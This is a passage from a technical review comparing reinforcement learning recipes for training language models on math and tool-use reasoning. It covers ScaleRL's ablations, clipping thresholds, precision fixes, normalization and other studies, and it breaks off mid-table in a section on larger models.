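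The alternative, PipelineRL, runs continuously. Generators start new answers as soon as they have room, and trainers send out new parameters after every update, even if a generator is partway through an answer. The newer model then writes the rest of that answer, but the stored calculations for the earlier tokens still come from the old model. In PipelineRL, the trainers can get at most k updates ahead of the generators.

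Khatri and colleagues found that the two schemes had similar ceilings but that PipelineRL had a much higher B. Limits of four and eight updates worked equally well, and the team used eight for the remaining tests. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter article about the study, reports that this kind of streaming gives a more than fourfold gain in throughput over standard implementations.

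Higher throughput alone wouldn't raise B, though. If the conventional scheme wasted the same share of GPU time throughout a run, it would need the same multiple of compute to reach every point on its curve, which would raise C_mid without changing B. A higher B means that PipelineRL's advantage grew during training. This could happen if idle time increased, for example because answer lengths became more uneven, or if fresher rollouts made later updates more useful. The paper mentions both idle time and fresher rollouts but doesn't test their effects separately. The equal results for limits of four and eight suggest that small differences in freshness don't matter much.

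### Loss function and precision

With PipelineRL in the baseline, the largest gains came from changing the loss function and numerical precision. GSPO and CISPO both had much higher ceilings than *DAPO*'s loss. CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training, so Khatri and colleagues chose it for ScaleRL.

The precision fix addresses a mismatch between the program that generates answers and the program that updates the model. The two do arithmetic differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities even when the parameters are identical. The importance ratio divides one program's probability by the other's, so it can differ from 1 before the model has changed. MiniMax had found that the mismatch was especially large in the output layer, which gives every possible next token a score, so it used 32-bit numbers for that layer in both programs.

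A rough calculation shows why rounding there could matter. For numbers near 20, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125. Suppose the two programs compute almost the same score for an unlikely token, but one rounds it to 20 and the other to 20.125. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so the two probabilities differ by about 13 percent, which is half the increase needed to reach an upper clipping limit of 1.26.

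Adding the precision fix to the baseline raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Khatri and colleagues say that many of their winning choices improved both the ceiling and efficiency, but that this fix was an exception.

### Averaging, normalization and filtering

Averaging the loss by prompt, as *DAPO* does, gave a higher ceiling than either GRPO's sample average or an average over all tokens in the batch.

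The choice of advantage normalization made almost no difference. Khatri and colleagues compared dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, as in GRPO, with dividing by the batch's standard deviation and with not dividing at all, as in Dr. GRPO. The batch version was marginally better, and they chose it partly because they considered it theoretically sound.

Two of the rules in this comparison are more alike than they seem. The batch version and Dr. GRPO's rule differ only in the overall size of the update, and the study's optimizer, AdamW, removes much of that difference by rescaling each update according to the size of recent ones. Only GRPO's rule changes how much one prompt counts relative to another. Its result was similar to the others, which suggests that the difficulty bias described by Liu, Chen and colleagues had little effect in this setup.

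Prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong contribute no gradient, but the baseline still counts them in the average. If 24 of the 48 prompts are like this, averaging over only the other 24 would double the size of the update. Zero-variance filtering does this by leaving the prompts with no gradient out of the average. Unlike *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling, it doesn't replace them, so the number of useful prompts still varies from batch to batch.

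The filtered run had a higher ceiling, though it isn't obvious why. AdamW would largely cancel a constant reduction in the size of updates, so the filter should matter mainly when the share of unanimous prompts changes between batches. In that case, the filter gives a batch with few useful prompts as large an update as a batch with many, even though the smaller sample is noisier.

The last change in the first round, No-Positive-Resampling, also raised the ceiling. It permanently removes a prompt once the model's recorded pass rate on it reaches 90 percent. For a prompt visited once with 16 rollouts, that means at least 15 correct answers. Prompts that have become easy usually stay easy, so generating more answers to them uses compute but teaches the model little.

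### The ScaleRL recipe

ScaleRL combines the winners and contains no new algorithm. It uses PipelineRL with a limit of eight updates, interrupts long answers, computes the output layer in 32-bit precision and maximizes

$$
J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o_1|+\dots+|o_G|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(\min(r_{i,t},c)\big)\,\hat A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right]
$$

$$
\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\sigma_{\mathrm{batch}}}
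$$

The sum over tokens is CISPO's loss, where c caps the importance ratio. The fraction in front of it produces the prompt average. σ_batch is the standard deviation of the rewards across the whole batch, after subtracting each prompt's mean. The average 𝔼 covers only prompts that have both right and wrong answers in the current batch and a past pass rate below 90 percent.

### What happened when they removed each part

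In each leave-one-out run, Khatri and colleagues reverted one part of ScaleRL to its baseline version. For length control, which the first round hadn't tested, they replaced interruptions with a penalty on long correct answers. The penalty starts at 12,000 tokens and rises steadily to 1 at 14,000, so a correct answer of 13,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1.

| Part of ScaleRL | Result when added to the baseline | Replacement in the leave-one-out run | Leave-one-out result |
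|---|---|---|---|
| PipelineRL | Similar ceiling, much higher B | PPO-off-policy with eight updates | Same ceiling within 0.02 |
| CISPO loss | Much higher ceiling than *DAPO*'s loss | *DAPO*'s loss | Same ceiling within 0.02; B of 1.77 instead of 2.01 |
| 32-bit output layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Lower precision | Same ceiling within 0.02 |
| Prompt average | Highest ceiling of three options | Sample average | Same ceiling within 0.02 |
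| Batch-level normalization | Marginally better than two alternatives | Prompt-level normalization | Same ceiling within 0.02 |
| Zero-variance filtering | Higher ceiling | All prompts count in the average | Same ceiling within 0.02 |
| No-Positive-Resampling | Higher ceiling | None listed | None listed |
| Interruptions | Already in the baseline | Length penalty | Same ceiling within 0.02 |

The second-round ceilings are more reliable than the first-round ones because measured performance is close to the ceiling by the end of a leave-one-out run. With ScaleRL's standard parameters, a run achieves about 70 percent of its total gain by 4,000 GPU-hours and 97 percent by 16,000.

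ScaleRL had the highest B of all the variants when Khatri and colleagues refitted the runs with a shared ceiling. The refit is presumably why its B is 2.01 here rather than the 1.92 from its ordinary fit. B has no error margin, so the ranking of the variants is less certain than the finding that their ceilings are similar.

A margin of 0.02 can also hide small effects, so the leave-one-out runs rule out only large individual ones. A tweak that raised the ceiling by one percentage point would look the same as one that did nothing, and several such gains could add up to a useful one.

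In the first round, the averaging rule and the removal of solved prompts (No-Positive-Resampling) seemed to raise the ceiling, but the abstract lists loss averaging and curriculum among the details that mainly affect efficiency. The leave-one-out result explains this difference for averaging. The paper lists no such run for No-Positive-Resampling, the only curriculum tested.

The paper is also inconsistent about the asynchronous scheme. The abstract says it mainly affects efficiency, but an appendix calls it one of the most consequential choices because it also shifts the ceiling. The ceilings were similar in both rounds, which supports the abstract. Khatri and colleagues kept the abstract's claim when they presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026, listing PipelineRL under training efficiency in their slides.

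### Why did the largest gains disappear?

The loss function and the precision fix each raised the ceiling a lot when added to the baseline, but removing either from ScaleRL made little difference. The gains were also not additive. The baseline with only the precision fix had a ceiling of 0.61. ScaleRL has the same ceiling, even though it combines that fix with CISPO, the prompt average and both kinds of filtering, each of which had raised the ceiling on its own.

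The likely explanation is that these tweaks substitute for one another. If two of them fix the same problem, adding either one to a recipe that has the problem produces a large gain. Removing one from a recipe with both does little because the other still fixes the problem.

Rounding errors could be the problem that the precision fix and CISPO both address. Under *DAPO*'s loss with an upper limit of 1.26, a 13 percent error uses up half the permitted range, so some tokens stop contributing to the update mainly because of rounding. 32-bit precision removes most of the error, which lets the clip work as intended. CISPO doesn't remove the error but makes it less harmful, because a token with a ratio of 1.3 stays in the update with a weight of 1.3. Khatri and colleagues support part of this account by attributing the precision fix's large benefit under GRPO- and *DAPO*-style losses to fewer numerical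 instabilities.

The table shows which combinations of the two tweaks they tested.

| Loss | Output layer | Ceiling with the rest of the baseline | Ceiling with the rest of ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Lower precision | 0.52 | Not reported |
| *DAPO* | 32-bit | 0.61 | Same as ScaleRL within 0.02 |
| CISPO | Lower precision | Much higher than with *DAPO*'s loss | Same as ScaleRL within 0.02 |
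| CISPO | 32-bit | Not reported | 0.61 |

The most informative experiment still missing is one that removes both tweaks from ScaleRL at once. If only these two tweaks fix the problem, the ceiling should fall towards 0.52. If it stayed near 0.61, some other part of ScaleRL must also be preventing the problem.

The baseline's curve gives a second reason to doubt that the tweaks raised a true ceiling. It rests on only about 13 readings, and the last of them may already show the start of the baseline's breakdown, which came at about 3,500 GPU-hours, roughly when the first-round runs ended.

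A stalled run can easily look like one with a low ceiling. If ScaleRL had stopped improving at 3,500 GPU-hours, its parameters imply that it would have leveled off at a pass rate of 50 to 54 percent, assuming a starting pass rate of 30 to 40 percent. The baseline's fitted ceiling of 52 percent is in the middle of that range. The first-round evidence therefore can't rule out that the baseline was on ScaleRL's curve until it broke down, though the match doesn't prove it.

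This explanation fits how long each variant stayed stable. *DAPO*'s loss with an upper ε of 0.26 stayed stable for about 5,000 GPU-hours, the precision fix for about 6,000 and CISPO for about 7,000. Each change let the model keep improving for longer than the baseline did, which could appear as a higher ceiling in a fit to early readings.

In their slides, Khatri and colleagues still list the loss function and precision as choices that raise the ceiling, and warn that longer training can't fix a recipe with a low one. That is true of a run that has leveled off or collapsed, but in these experiments the precision fix alone brought the baseline up to ScaleRL's ceiling. Larger batches and longer answers raised ScaleRL itself from 0.61 to 0.645. The tweaks seem to have brought a faulty recipe up to a limit set by the model, the data, the batch size and the answer length.

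### Are redundant tweaks worth keeping?

Khatri and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't leave these choices at their defaults. A part that is redundant in one recipe may matter a lot in another. The precision fix hardly matters for ScaleRL on the 8-billion-parameter model, but it helps a great deal with *DAPO*-style losses, and the researchers also report a benefit for ScaleRL on a larger mixture-of-experts model. CISPO is more efficient than *DAPO*'s loss even where the ceilings are the same.

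This is a good argument for keeping safeguards that add little overhead. CISPO takes no more computation than the loss it replaces, and the precision fix affects only one layer. A failed run can waste thousands of GPU-hours, so even a small chance of preventing one justifies that overhead.

But the argument supports a more modest claim than the first-round results seemed to, because the benefit of a tweak that prevents a failure depends on how likely the failure was without it. A developer with a stable recipe shouldn't expect another 9 points from the precision fix. The leave-one-out runs also don't show that ScaleRL needs all its parts. They removed only one part at a time, so a recipe without three or four of them might do just as well.

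### Sensitivity to the clipping threshold

Another weakness of *DAPO*'s loss is its sensitivity to the upper clipping threshold, ε. Khatri and colleagues found that as this threshold increased, the fitted ceiling rose to a maximum and then fell. In their plot, the ceiling is 0.530 at a threshold of 0.26 but only 0.480 at 0.27. GRPO normally uses 0.2, and the original *DAPO* recipe uses 0.28.

They conclude that the threshold changes the ceiling, unlike the many settings that affect only speed. But clipping doesn't easily explain the size of the effect. For a token with a probability of 0.01, moving ε from 0.26 to 0.27 raises the limit from 0.0126 to 0.0127. Such a small change seems unlikely to directly cause a loss of 5 percentage points. The two runs may have become unstable at different times. The study also doesn't report how much repeated runs with *DAPO*'s loss vary, so chance may account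 for part of the gap.

If the threshold really changes the ceiling, developers need to tune it carefully for each new setup. A single test of *DAPO*'s loss is also unreliable if the runs differ by chance. Published comparisons with *DAPO* can mislead too if the researchers tuned their own method but left *DAPO*'s threshold at its default, since that alone might produce a gain of several points.

CISPO was much less sensitive to its cap, with no significant differences between values of 4, 5 and 8. One likely reason is that few tokens become four times as probable between sampling and the update, so these caps rarely apply. A token that exceeds the cap also still contributes to the update, whereas *DAPO*'s threshold is much closer to 1 and determines whether a token contributes at all. The test covered only loose caps, so it doesn't show that a tight cap such as 1.3 would work equally well.

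GSPO worked well with upper clipping thresholds of about 0.004 and above, and small changes within that range had little effect. The range its developers recommend, with an upper threshold of 0.0004, did not work well in this setup. For a 1,000-token answer, a threshold of 0.0004 stops updates once the whole answer has become about 1.5 times as likely, while 0.004 allows it to become about 54 times as likely.

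Even with a suitable threshold, several GSPO runs suddenly got worse in the middle of training. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues could recover by restarting from an earlier saved version. They looked for a bug and didn't find one. These failures were their main reason for preferring CISPO, since the two losses had similar ceilings.

### Unfinished answers as a warning sign

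Training usually broke down when 10 to 15 percent of answers were unfinished. Khatri and colleagues point out that the effective batch is smaller at that level.

The smaller batch can't be the whole explanation for the breakdowns. Losing 15 percent of 768 rollouts leaves about 650, but ScaleRL had almost the same ceiling with only 512 rollouts per batch (0.605) as with 768. Which answers are lost may matter more, because the long ones probably come disproportionately from hard problems. Or the answers may be growing longer because the model is already deteriorating.

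Lower shares did no visible harm. ScaleRL stayed stable with 2,048 rollouts per batch even though the share sometimes approached 7 percent. When the researchers raised the length limit to about 32,000 tokens, the share rose briefly to about 4 percent and then fell below 2 percent.

### Whole recipes compared

In the final comparison, Khatri and colleagues trained the same model separately with ScaleRL and with four recipes based on published work. One follows the recipe for Magistral, a reasoning model from Mistral.

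| Recipe | Loss and precision | Scheduling | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, after DeepSeek | GRPO, ε of 0.2 in both directions | PPO-off-policy | Sample average |
| *DAPO* | *DAPO*, ε of 0.2 below and 0.26 above | PPO-off-policy | Prompt average |
| Magistral | Similar to *DAPO* | PipelineRL | Similar to *DAPO* |
| MiniMax | CISPO, 32-bit output layer | PPO-off-policy | Prompt average |
| ScaleRL | CISPO, 32-bit output layer | PipelineRL | Prompt average |

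ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 0.61. Only ScaleRL and MiniMax stayed close to their forecasts in extended runs, and they are also the only two recipes that combine CISPO with the precision fix. This is consistent with the idea that those tweaks help mainly by improving stability.

The GRPO recipe also shows how fragile the first-round baseline was. GRPO ran for about 6,000 GPU-hours before failing, compared with 3,500 for the baseline, even though the baseline had both PipelineRL and *DAPO*'s asymmetric clip. PipelineRL fits more updates into each GPU-hour, so the two may have failed after a similar number of updates. Alternatively, the wider clip may have made the baseline less stable. In either case, the first round tested each tweak in a recipe that was close to failing, where improving stability helps most.

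Khatri and colleagues reimplemented all four rivals in Meta's software, changing *DAPO* the most. Each generator had a fixed share of the prompts, so a generator with many unanimous groups would have delayed the others under dynamic sampling. They instead used a batch of 1,280 rollouts and discarded the unanimous groups, which left more than the 768 rollouts that ScaleRL started with. They did the same for MiniMax.

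They argue that the larger batch gave *DAPO* an advantage, if anything. That is probably right about the ceiling, since ScaleRL's own ceiling rose with a much larger batch. But larger batches also slowed ScaleRL's early progress, so *DAPO* and MiniMax may have looked less efficient than they would with ScaleRL's batch size. The paper also lists only one learning rate for its reinforcement learning runs, which may not suit every recipe equally well.

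The ranking is therefore good evidence that ScaleRL was the best of these five recipes in Meta's setup, but weaker evidence of how the others perform when their own developers use them. It also can't show which tweak put ScaleRL ahead, because most of the recipes differ in several ways. *DAPO* and Magistral come closest to a controlled comparison, since they differ mainly in scheduling. Interconnects draws a similar lesson from the study, that plain GRPO is far behind the best recipes and that the hard part is finding the combination of tricks that works for a particular model and dataset.

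## What do other comparisons under one setup find?

Khatri and colleagues ran nearly all their tests on one 8-billion-parameter model and one set of math problems. Other groups have also compared tweaks under a single setup. Most of their runs are shorter or use smaller models, but together they cover a range of starting models, problem difficulties and tasks. These groups find that the choice of algorithm usually matters much less than whether the model is trained with reinforcement learning at all, and that some tweaks help one kind of model and hurt another.

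### Fourteen algorithms on one small model

The widest comparison is in Zhou's *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Math Reasoning*, an undated, single-author manuscript that cites work from February 2026. Zhou used 14 reinforcement learning variants to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one. Each variant ran for 675 steps with the same learning rate, batch size and number of rollouts. The table gives each variant's average score on six math benchmarks. The model averaged 38.00 before training.

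| Variant | Main difference from GRPO | Average |
|---|---|---|
| SAPO | Fades tokens out gradually instead of clipping them | 48.91 |
| Dr. GRPO | No division by standard deviation or answer length | 48.59 |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | Prompt mean, batch standard deviation | 48.59 |
| GMPO | Geometric mean over tokens | 48.54 |
| RLOO | Compares each rollout with the rest of its group | 48.23 |
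| GRPO without drift penalty | No drift penalty | 48.22 |
| PPO | Separate value model | 47.91 |
| GRPO | None | 47.83 |
| GSPO | One ratio for the whole rollout | 47.50 |
| GRPO with TIS | Reweights tokens that the two programs score differently | 47.38 |
| GRPO with IcePop | Drops tokens that the two programs score very differently | 47.25 |
| REINFORCE++ | Batch mean, batch standard deviation | 47.17 |
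| CISPO | Caps the ratio and keeps the token | 46.40 |
| DAPO | Asymmetric clip, token-level loss, dynamic sampling, length penalty | 45.68 |

Twelve of the 14 variants finished within 1.8 points of each other, and even DAPO achieved 70 percent of SAPO's gain. If SAPO had scored one point lower, it would have tied for sixth. Zhou reports no repeat runs, so readers can't tell how much of the ranking is due to chance.

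RLOO's advantages are proportional to Dr. GRPO's, yet RLOO scored 0.36 points lower, which gives a rough sense of how much scores can differ between closely related algorithms. Zhou credits RLOO's 0.40-point lead over GRPO to its better advantage estimate, but a gap that small could come from chance or another implementation detail. The table is good evidence that most relatives of GRPO deliver similar gains in a short run on this model, but it doesn't reliably show which is best.

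### How far does a plain recipe get?

In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer (4,380 steps) with a deliberately simple recipe. They used GRPO without the drift penalty, kept every setting fixed, and adopted only one tweak, *DAPO*'s asymmetric clip, which they consider part of the baseline. The run took about 15 days on 32 GPUs, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours.

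The model's average on nine math benchmarks rose from 37.7 to 54.9 percent. ProRL-V2, which started from the same model and went through nine training stages with changing settings, scored 53.1. Without adjustment, the plain recipe also raised the average of a second 1.5-billion-parameter model, OpenMath-Nemotron, from 56.7 to 64.3. QuestA, which adds partial solutions to the problems as hints, had reached 63.8 starting from that same model.

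He, Qu and colleagues estimate that they used half as much compute as these rivals. They multiply the number of rollouts by the maximum answer length, then double the rivals' totals on the assumption that dynamic sampling discards half of all rollouts. Without the doubling, ProRL-V2's total is about the same as theirs. The recipes also use different training data, so comparing the finished models doesn't isolate the effect of any one part of a recipe. Still, the results show that a model trained with a simple recipe can keep improving for thousands of steps and match models trained with more complicated ones.

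The controlled part of the study added two common tricks to the plain recipe. The first was a penalty on answers that came within 4,000 tokens of the length limit. It lowered the score on AIME 2024, a competition math test, from 55 to 50 percent. The second was a more lenient checker that accepts correct answers in unusual formats. With both additions, the score fell to 45 percent. None of these tests used the checker alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

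Both additions reduced entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy stayed around 1.2 to 1.4 under the plain recipe but fell to 0.5 to 0.6 with either addition. The researchers think the penalty pushed the model towards short answers before it had explored enough alternatives.

The scores separated only after about 2,000 steps, so a test as short as Zhou's would have ended long before the harm appeared. However, the paper reports no repeat runs, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The paper's scores for the plain recipe on AIME 2024 also range from 52.6 to 58 percent, depending on the checkpoint and evaluation, a spread as large as the penalty's effect. Meta's leave-one-out run with a length penalty showed no clear change in the ceiling, so the penalty may be harmful only in some recipes.

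### When each tweak helped

In *Tricks or Traps?* (August 2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba and several universities examined when each tweak is useful. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using two versions of each size. The base version has only had pretraining, while the aligned version has had further training to follow instructions and reason.

The study used three training sets of 5,000 problems each. The easy set contains mostly grade-school problems. The medium set has the easiest problems from a collection called DeepMath, and the hard set samples the same collection with more weight on difficult ones. The study excluded many true-or-false questions, which a model can answer correctly after faulty reasoning. Each training step used 1,024 rollouts, usually limited to about 8,000 tokens each. The study measured results on six math benchmarks.

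| Tweak | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| No division by standard deviation | Easy problems | Hard problems, where it made little difference |
| Prompt mean with batch standard deviation | Base models of both sizes | No comparison on aligned models |
| Asymmetric clip | Aligned models | Base models, where it sometimes hurt |
| Token-level loss | 8B base model, especially on hard problems | 8B aligned model, where averaging within each answer usually did better |
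| Overlong filtering | Answers limited to 8,000 tokens | Answers limited to 20,000 tokens, where the benefit was much smaller |

Overlong filtering ignores answers that hit the length limit instead of treating them as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, many of these answers contain sound reasoning that was cut off. With a limit of 20,000, more of them are endless repetition, so treating them as wrong does less harm. The gain from filtering therefore shrinks with one kind of scale, the length of answers.

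The paper presents its results as curves without exact scores, and its configuration lists one seed and 500 steps. The aligned models improved by only about 2 percent during training, so any differences between tweaks on them are small. On the aligned 4B model, accuracy kept rising as the upper clipping threshold increased to 0.32, the highest value tested, while the 8B model did best at 0.28. Liu, Liu and colleagues call the pattern on the smaller model an apparent "scaling law", but a few short runs are too little evidence for that claim.

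### Where the studies agree on normalization

The comparisons mostly agree that GRPO doesn't need to divide advantages by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. *Tricks or Traps?* found that removing the division helped on easy problems, where most rollouts soon become correct and the standard deviation falls. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation doubles each advantage when half the rewards in the batch are 1, and multiplies it by about 4.6 when 95 percent are 1. On hard problems the rewards stayed varied, and removing the division changed little.

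In Zhou's comparison, three methods that don't divide by the prompt's standard deviation beat GRPO. Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE++ with baseline each led by 0.76 points, and RLOO led by only 0.40. Dr. GRPO also omits the drift penalty, and its lead over GRPO without that penalty is only 0.37. Khatri and colleagues saw almost no difference between the normalization rules. The benefit of skipping that division is therefore probably small, except when most of the training problems are easy.

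Subtracting the prompt's mean reward seems to matter more. In Zhou's test, REINFORCE++ scored 47.17 when it used the mean of the whole batch and 48.59 when it subtracted the prompt's mean first. The two versions also apply the drift penalty differently, so the mean may not explain the whole gap. Liu, Liu and colleagues likewise found the whole-batch version less stable under their default rewards. One likely reason is that it keeps giving credit for prompts the model already solves every time.

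However, they also report that the full batch version improves more steadily with a larger reward scale, which is hard to explain. With only two possible rewards, changing the scale multiplies the standard deviation and the distance from the mean by the same factor, so their ratio, the advantage, stays exactly the same. Either the software did something the formula leaves out, or the runs differed by chance.

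### Where they conflict on averaging

The evidence on loss averaging is less consistent. *Tricks or Traps?* recommends token-level loss for base models and averaging within each answer for aligned ones. Zhou's results seem at first to support the advice for aligned models, because the starting model could already reason and the two variants whose formulas use token-level loss, DAPO and CISPO, finished last.

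But Dr. GRPO also stops giving extra weight to tokens in short answers, and it finished near the top. DAPO and CISPO also differ from the other variants in several other ways, so averaging may not have caused their low scores.

Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, found a small difference in the other direction. They trained Qwen3-8B to complete tasks by chaining software tools, with each call's result feeding into the next. Their "batch-normalized GRPO" reached 98.56 percent accuracy, compared with 97.17 percent for standard GRPO. Despite the name, their main formula still divides the advantage by the prompt's standard deviation. It divides the loss by the number of tokens in the batch, which suggests that they were comparing ways of averaging the loss.

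If so, pooling tokens worked slightly better for tool use, while answer-level averaging worked better in Alibaba's math tests on a model of the same name and size. The type of starting model therefore can't fully explain the difference. The task, answer length and chance could all contribute, and none of these studies separates their effects.

### Clipping and the importance ratio

GRPO's loss contains both an importance ratio and a clip, and most comparisons change them together. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, argue that the clip does most of the work. Their derivation starts from a model π₀ and looks for a new model π that earns more reward without moving too far away. If τ sets the cost of moving, the best π satisfies this condition for any two answers to the same prompt:

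$$
r_1-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)}=r_2-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}
$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for answers y₁ and y₂. One can train towards this condition by penalizing the squared difference between the two sides for every pair of sampled answers. A single gradient step from π₀ is then proportional to

$$
\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i)
$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward. This is the familiar update from comparing answers within a group, and the derivation never assumes that π₀ wrote the answers. It therefore justifies the update on off-policy data without an importance ratio. It doesn't guarantee a good result, because an unrepresentative set of answers can still lead training towards a poor solution. Something has to limit the updates, and clipping does that. Yao and colleagues conclude that the usual clipping range can often be much wider without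 making training unstable.

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, seem to contradict them. They removed the ratio and the clip from GRPO and trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 grade-school problems. Average scores on English math benchmarks rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.5 for the smallest model, from 37.3 to 38.3 for the largest and from 20.1 to 20.2 for the third. More than half of the smallest model's gain came from a 2.5-point rise on one benchmark, AMC 2023.

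Both results can be right. Removing the ratio and the clip changes nothing when the model is updated only once per round of sampling. Carrino and colleagues' formula for their simplified algorithm assumes fresh rollouts of this kind. Yao and colleagues consider older rollouts, where the model may have changed since sampling.

Learning from failures did matter in the small-model tests. When Carrino and colleagues ignored all negative advantages, the smallest model scored 17.0, below its starting score of 19.8. The largest model scored 1.6 points lower than with ordinary GRPO.

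CISPO did well in Meta's long runs, which complicates the case for clipping. It keeps the ratio but drops no tokens, nearly the opposite of what follows from Yao and colleagues' argument. Whether training needs a tight limit probably depends on how old the rollouts are and what else keeps it stable.

### Two tweaks against GRPO and DAPO

Liu, Liu and colleagues combined the two tweaks that worked best on their base models into an algorithm called Lite PPO. It subtracts the prompt's mean reward from each reward, divides the result by the batch's standard deviation and uses token-level loss. Otherwise, it uses PPO's ordinary clipped loss without a value model. Lite PPO outperformed GRPO and DAPO on the 4B and 8B base models.

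On the 4B model, Lite PPO improved steadily while the other two methods peaked and then collapsed. The researchers attribute this mainly to the normalization rule, which keeps updates from becoming too large when a prompt's rewards are nearly identical. For the 8B model on hard problems, they also credit using token-level loss and leaving out overlong filtering.

The test favored Lite PPO in two ways. First, the researchers chose its parts using the same models and benchmarks they later used to test the full method, so some of its lead could come from picking tweaks that happened to do well there. Second, the comparison used only base models, where their results show that *DAPO*'s asymmetric clip brings little benefit or does harm. DAPO might well have won on aligned models, where that clip helped and token-level loss did not.

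Lite PPO's gain is therefore also small-scale and needs a larger test. The method was run for 500 steps, or about 13 passes through 5,000 problems, and has no published ceiling. ScaleRL includes both of Lite PPO's tweaks, and removing either one changed ScaleRL's ceiling by no more than 0.02, so they are unlikely to add much to a recipe that is already stable. They could still help a developer whose GRPO run keeps collapsing, because they are simple and add almost no computation.

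### Is DAPO better than GRPO?

*DAPO* began as a set of changes meant to improve GRPO, but later comparisons disagree about whether it does. Two papers offer useful evidence because they focus on applications, so their researchers had less reason to favor either algorithm. One is the tool-use study. In the other, *ProRetrieval*, You, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that search product listings and emails.

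| Study | Measure | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Average on six math benchmarks, 1.5B model | 47.8% | 45.7% |
| You and colleagues | Correct first result in product search, 4B model | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| You and colleagues | Correct first result in email search, 4B model | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Accuracy on chained tool calls, 8B model | 97.2% | 93.2% |

In the product-search task, GRPO peaked at step 300 and DAPO at step 420. Both scored much higher than the model's 68.0 percent before reinforcement learning. GRPO got worse after step 550 and fell sharply by step 1,200, while DAPO stayed stable. A developer who saves checkpoints and keeps the best one gets the same result from either method, but sooner with GRPO. With DAPO, the developer doesn't have to stop training at the right time. On email search, both methods remained stable.

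You et al. credit DAPO's stability partly to its asymmetric clip, which they say limits positive updates. But they raised the upper ε from 0.2 to 0.28, which loosens that limit by letting token probabilities rise further. They tightened the lower ε instead, from 0.2 to 0.1. The tighter lower ε, dynamic sampling or token-level loss could explain DAPO's stability, but You et al. didn't test these separately or repeat the runs with other seeds.

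In the tool-use study, the pattern was nearly the opposite. DAPO learned fastest, reaching about 0.9 of the maximum reward by step 100, but had the lowest accuracy of the three algorithms in the final evaluation. GRPO stayed between 0.72 and 0.75 from about step 100 to step 350, then jumped and approached 0.9. Someone who stopped at step 300 would have preferred DAPO to GRPO, although the early curves show reward during training and the final accuracy was measured on separate test queries.

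DAPO's deficit is too large to come from a few unlucky questions. Based on the reported percentages, the model trained with DAPO answered 714 of 766 queries correctly, compared with 755 for batch-normalized GRPO. Standard GRPO's 97.17 percent doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 766, so its evaluation may have differed. Changing the reward had a much larger effect than switching between these algorithms. Accuracy was only 66 percent with a simple reward for format and a correct final answer.

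The asymmetric clip, DAPO's best-known tweak, probably played no part in this result. Kulkarni and colleagues made one update per round of sampling, which keeps the ratio at 1, where clipping has no effect, and they held the other settings fixed when they changed the algorithm. Meta's version of DAPO left out the resampling step, You and colleagues changed the lower clipping threshold, and JustRL borrowed the clip but did worse with the length penalty. These studies use the name DAPO for different combinations of tweaks, so their scores can't show whether any one tweak is an improvement.

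## Do the results carry over to larger models?

Nearly all the comparisons so far used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Developers train much larger models, but few groups can afford to repeat an ablation at that size. Only a handful of studies provide direct evidence, and the one with the most striking result mostly tested methods other than reinforcement learning.

### A ranking that reversed

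*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The project, called oxRL, consisted of about 240 short runs in one codebase. The runs took about 235 GPU-hours in total, less than a tenth of what one of Meta's first-round ablations used. The models trained on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems, and were scored mainly on its 1,319 test problems.

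Only three of the eight methods are reinforcement learning: GRPO, GSPO and CISPO. A fourth, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches the model to imitate worked solutions. The other four learn from answers already marked as better or worse. The best known of these is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ to the same prompt q. It minimizes log(1 + e^(−z)), where

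$$
z_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid q)}\right]
$$

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model and β sets the scale. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with where the model began. SimPO, a variant of DPO, drops the frozen copy, averages over tokens and demands a margin γ:

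$$
z_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_+\mid q)}{|y_+|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_-\mid q)}{|y_-|}\right]-\gamma
$$

IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared one, and KTO trains on single answers labeled good or bad. The table gives GSM8K scores in percent. The strict rule counts an answer only if it appears in the required format, while the lenient rule also counts an answer found elsewhere in the response.

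| Method | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
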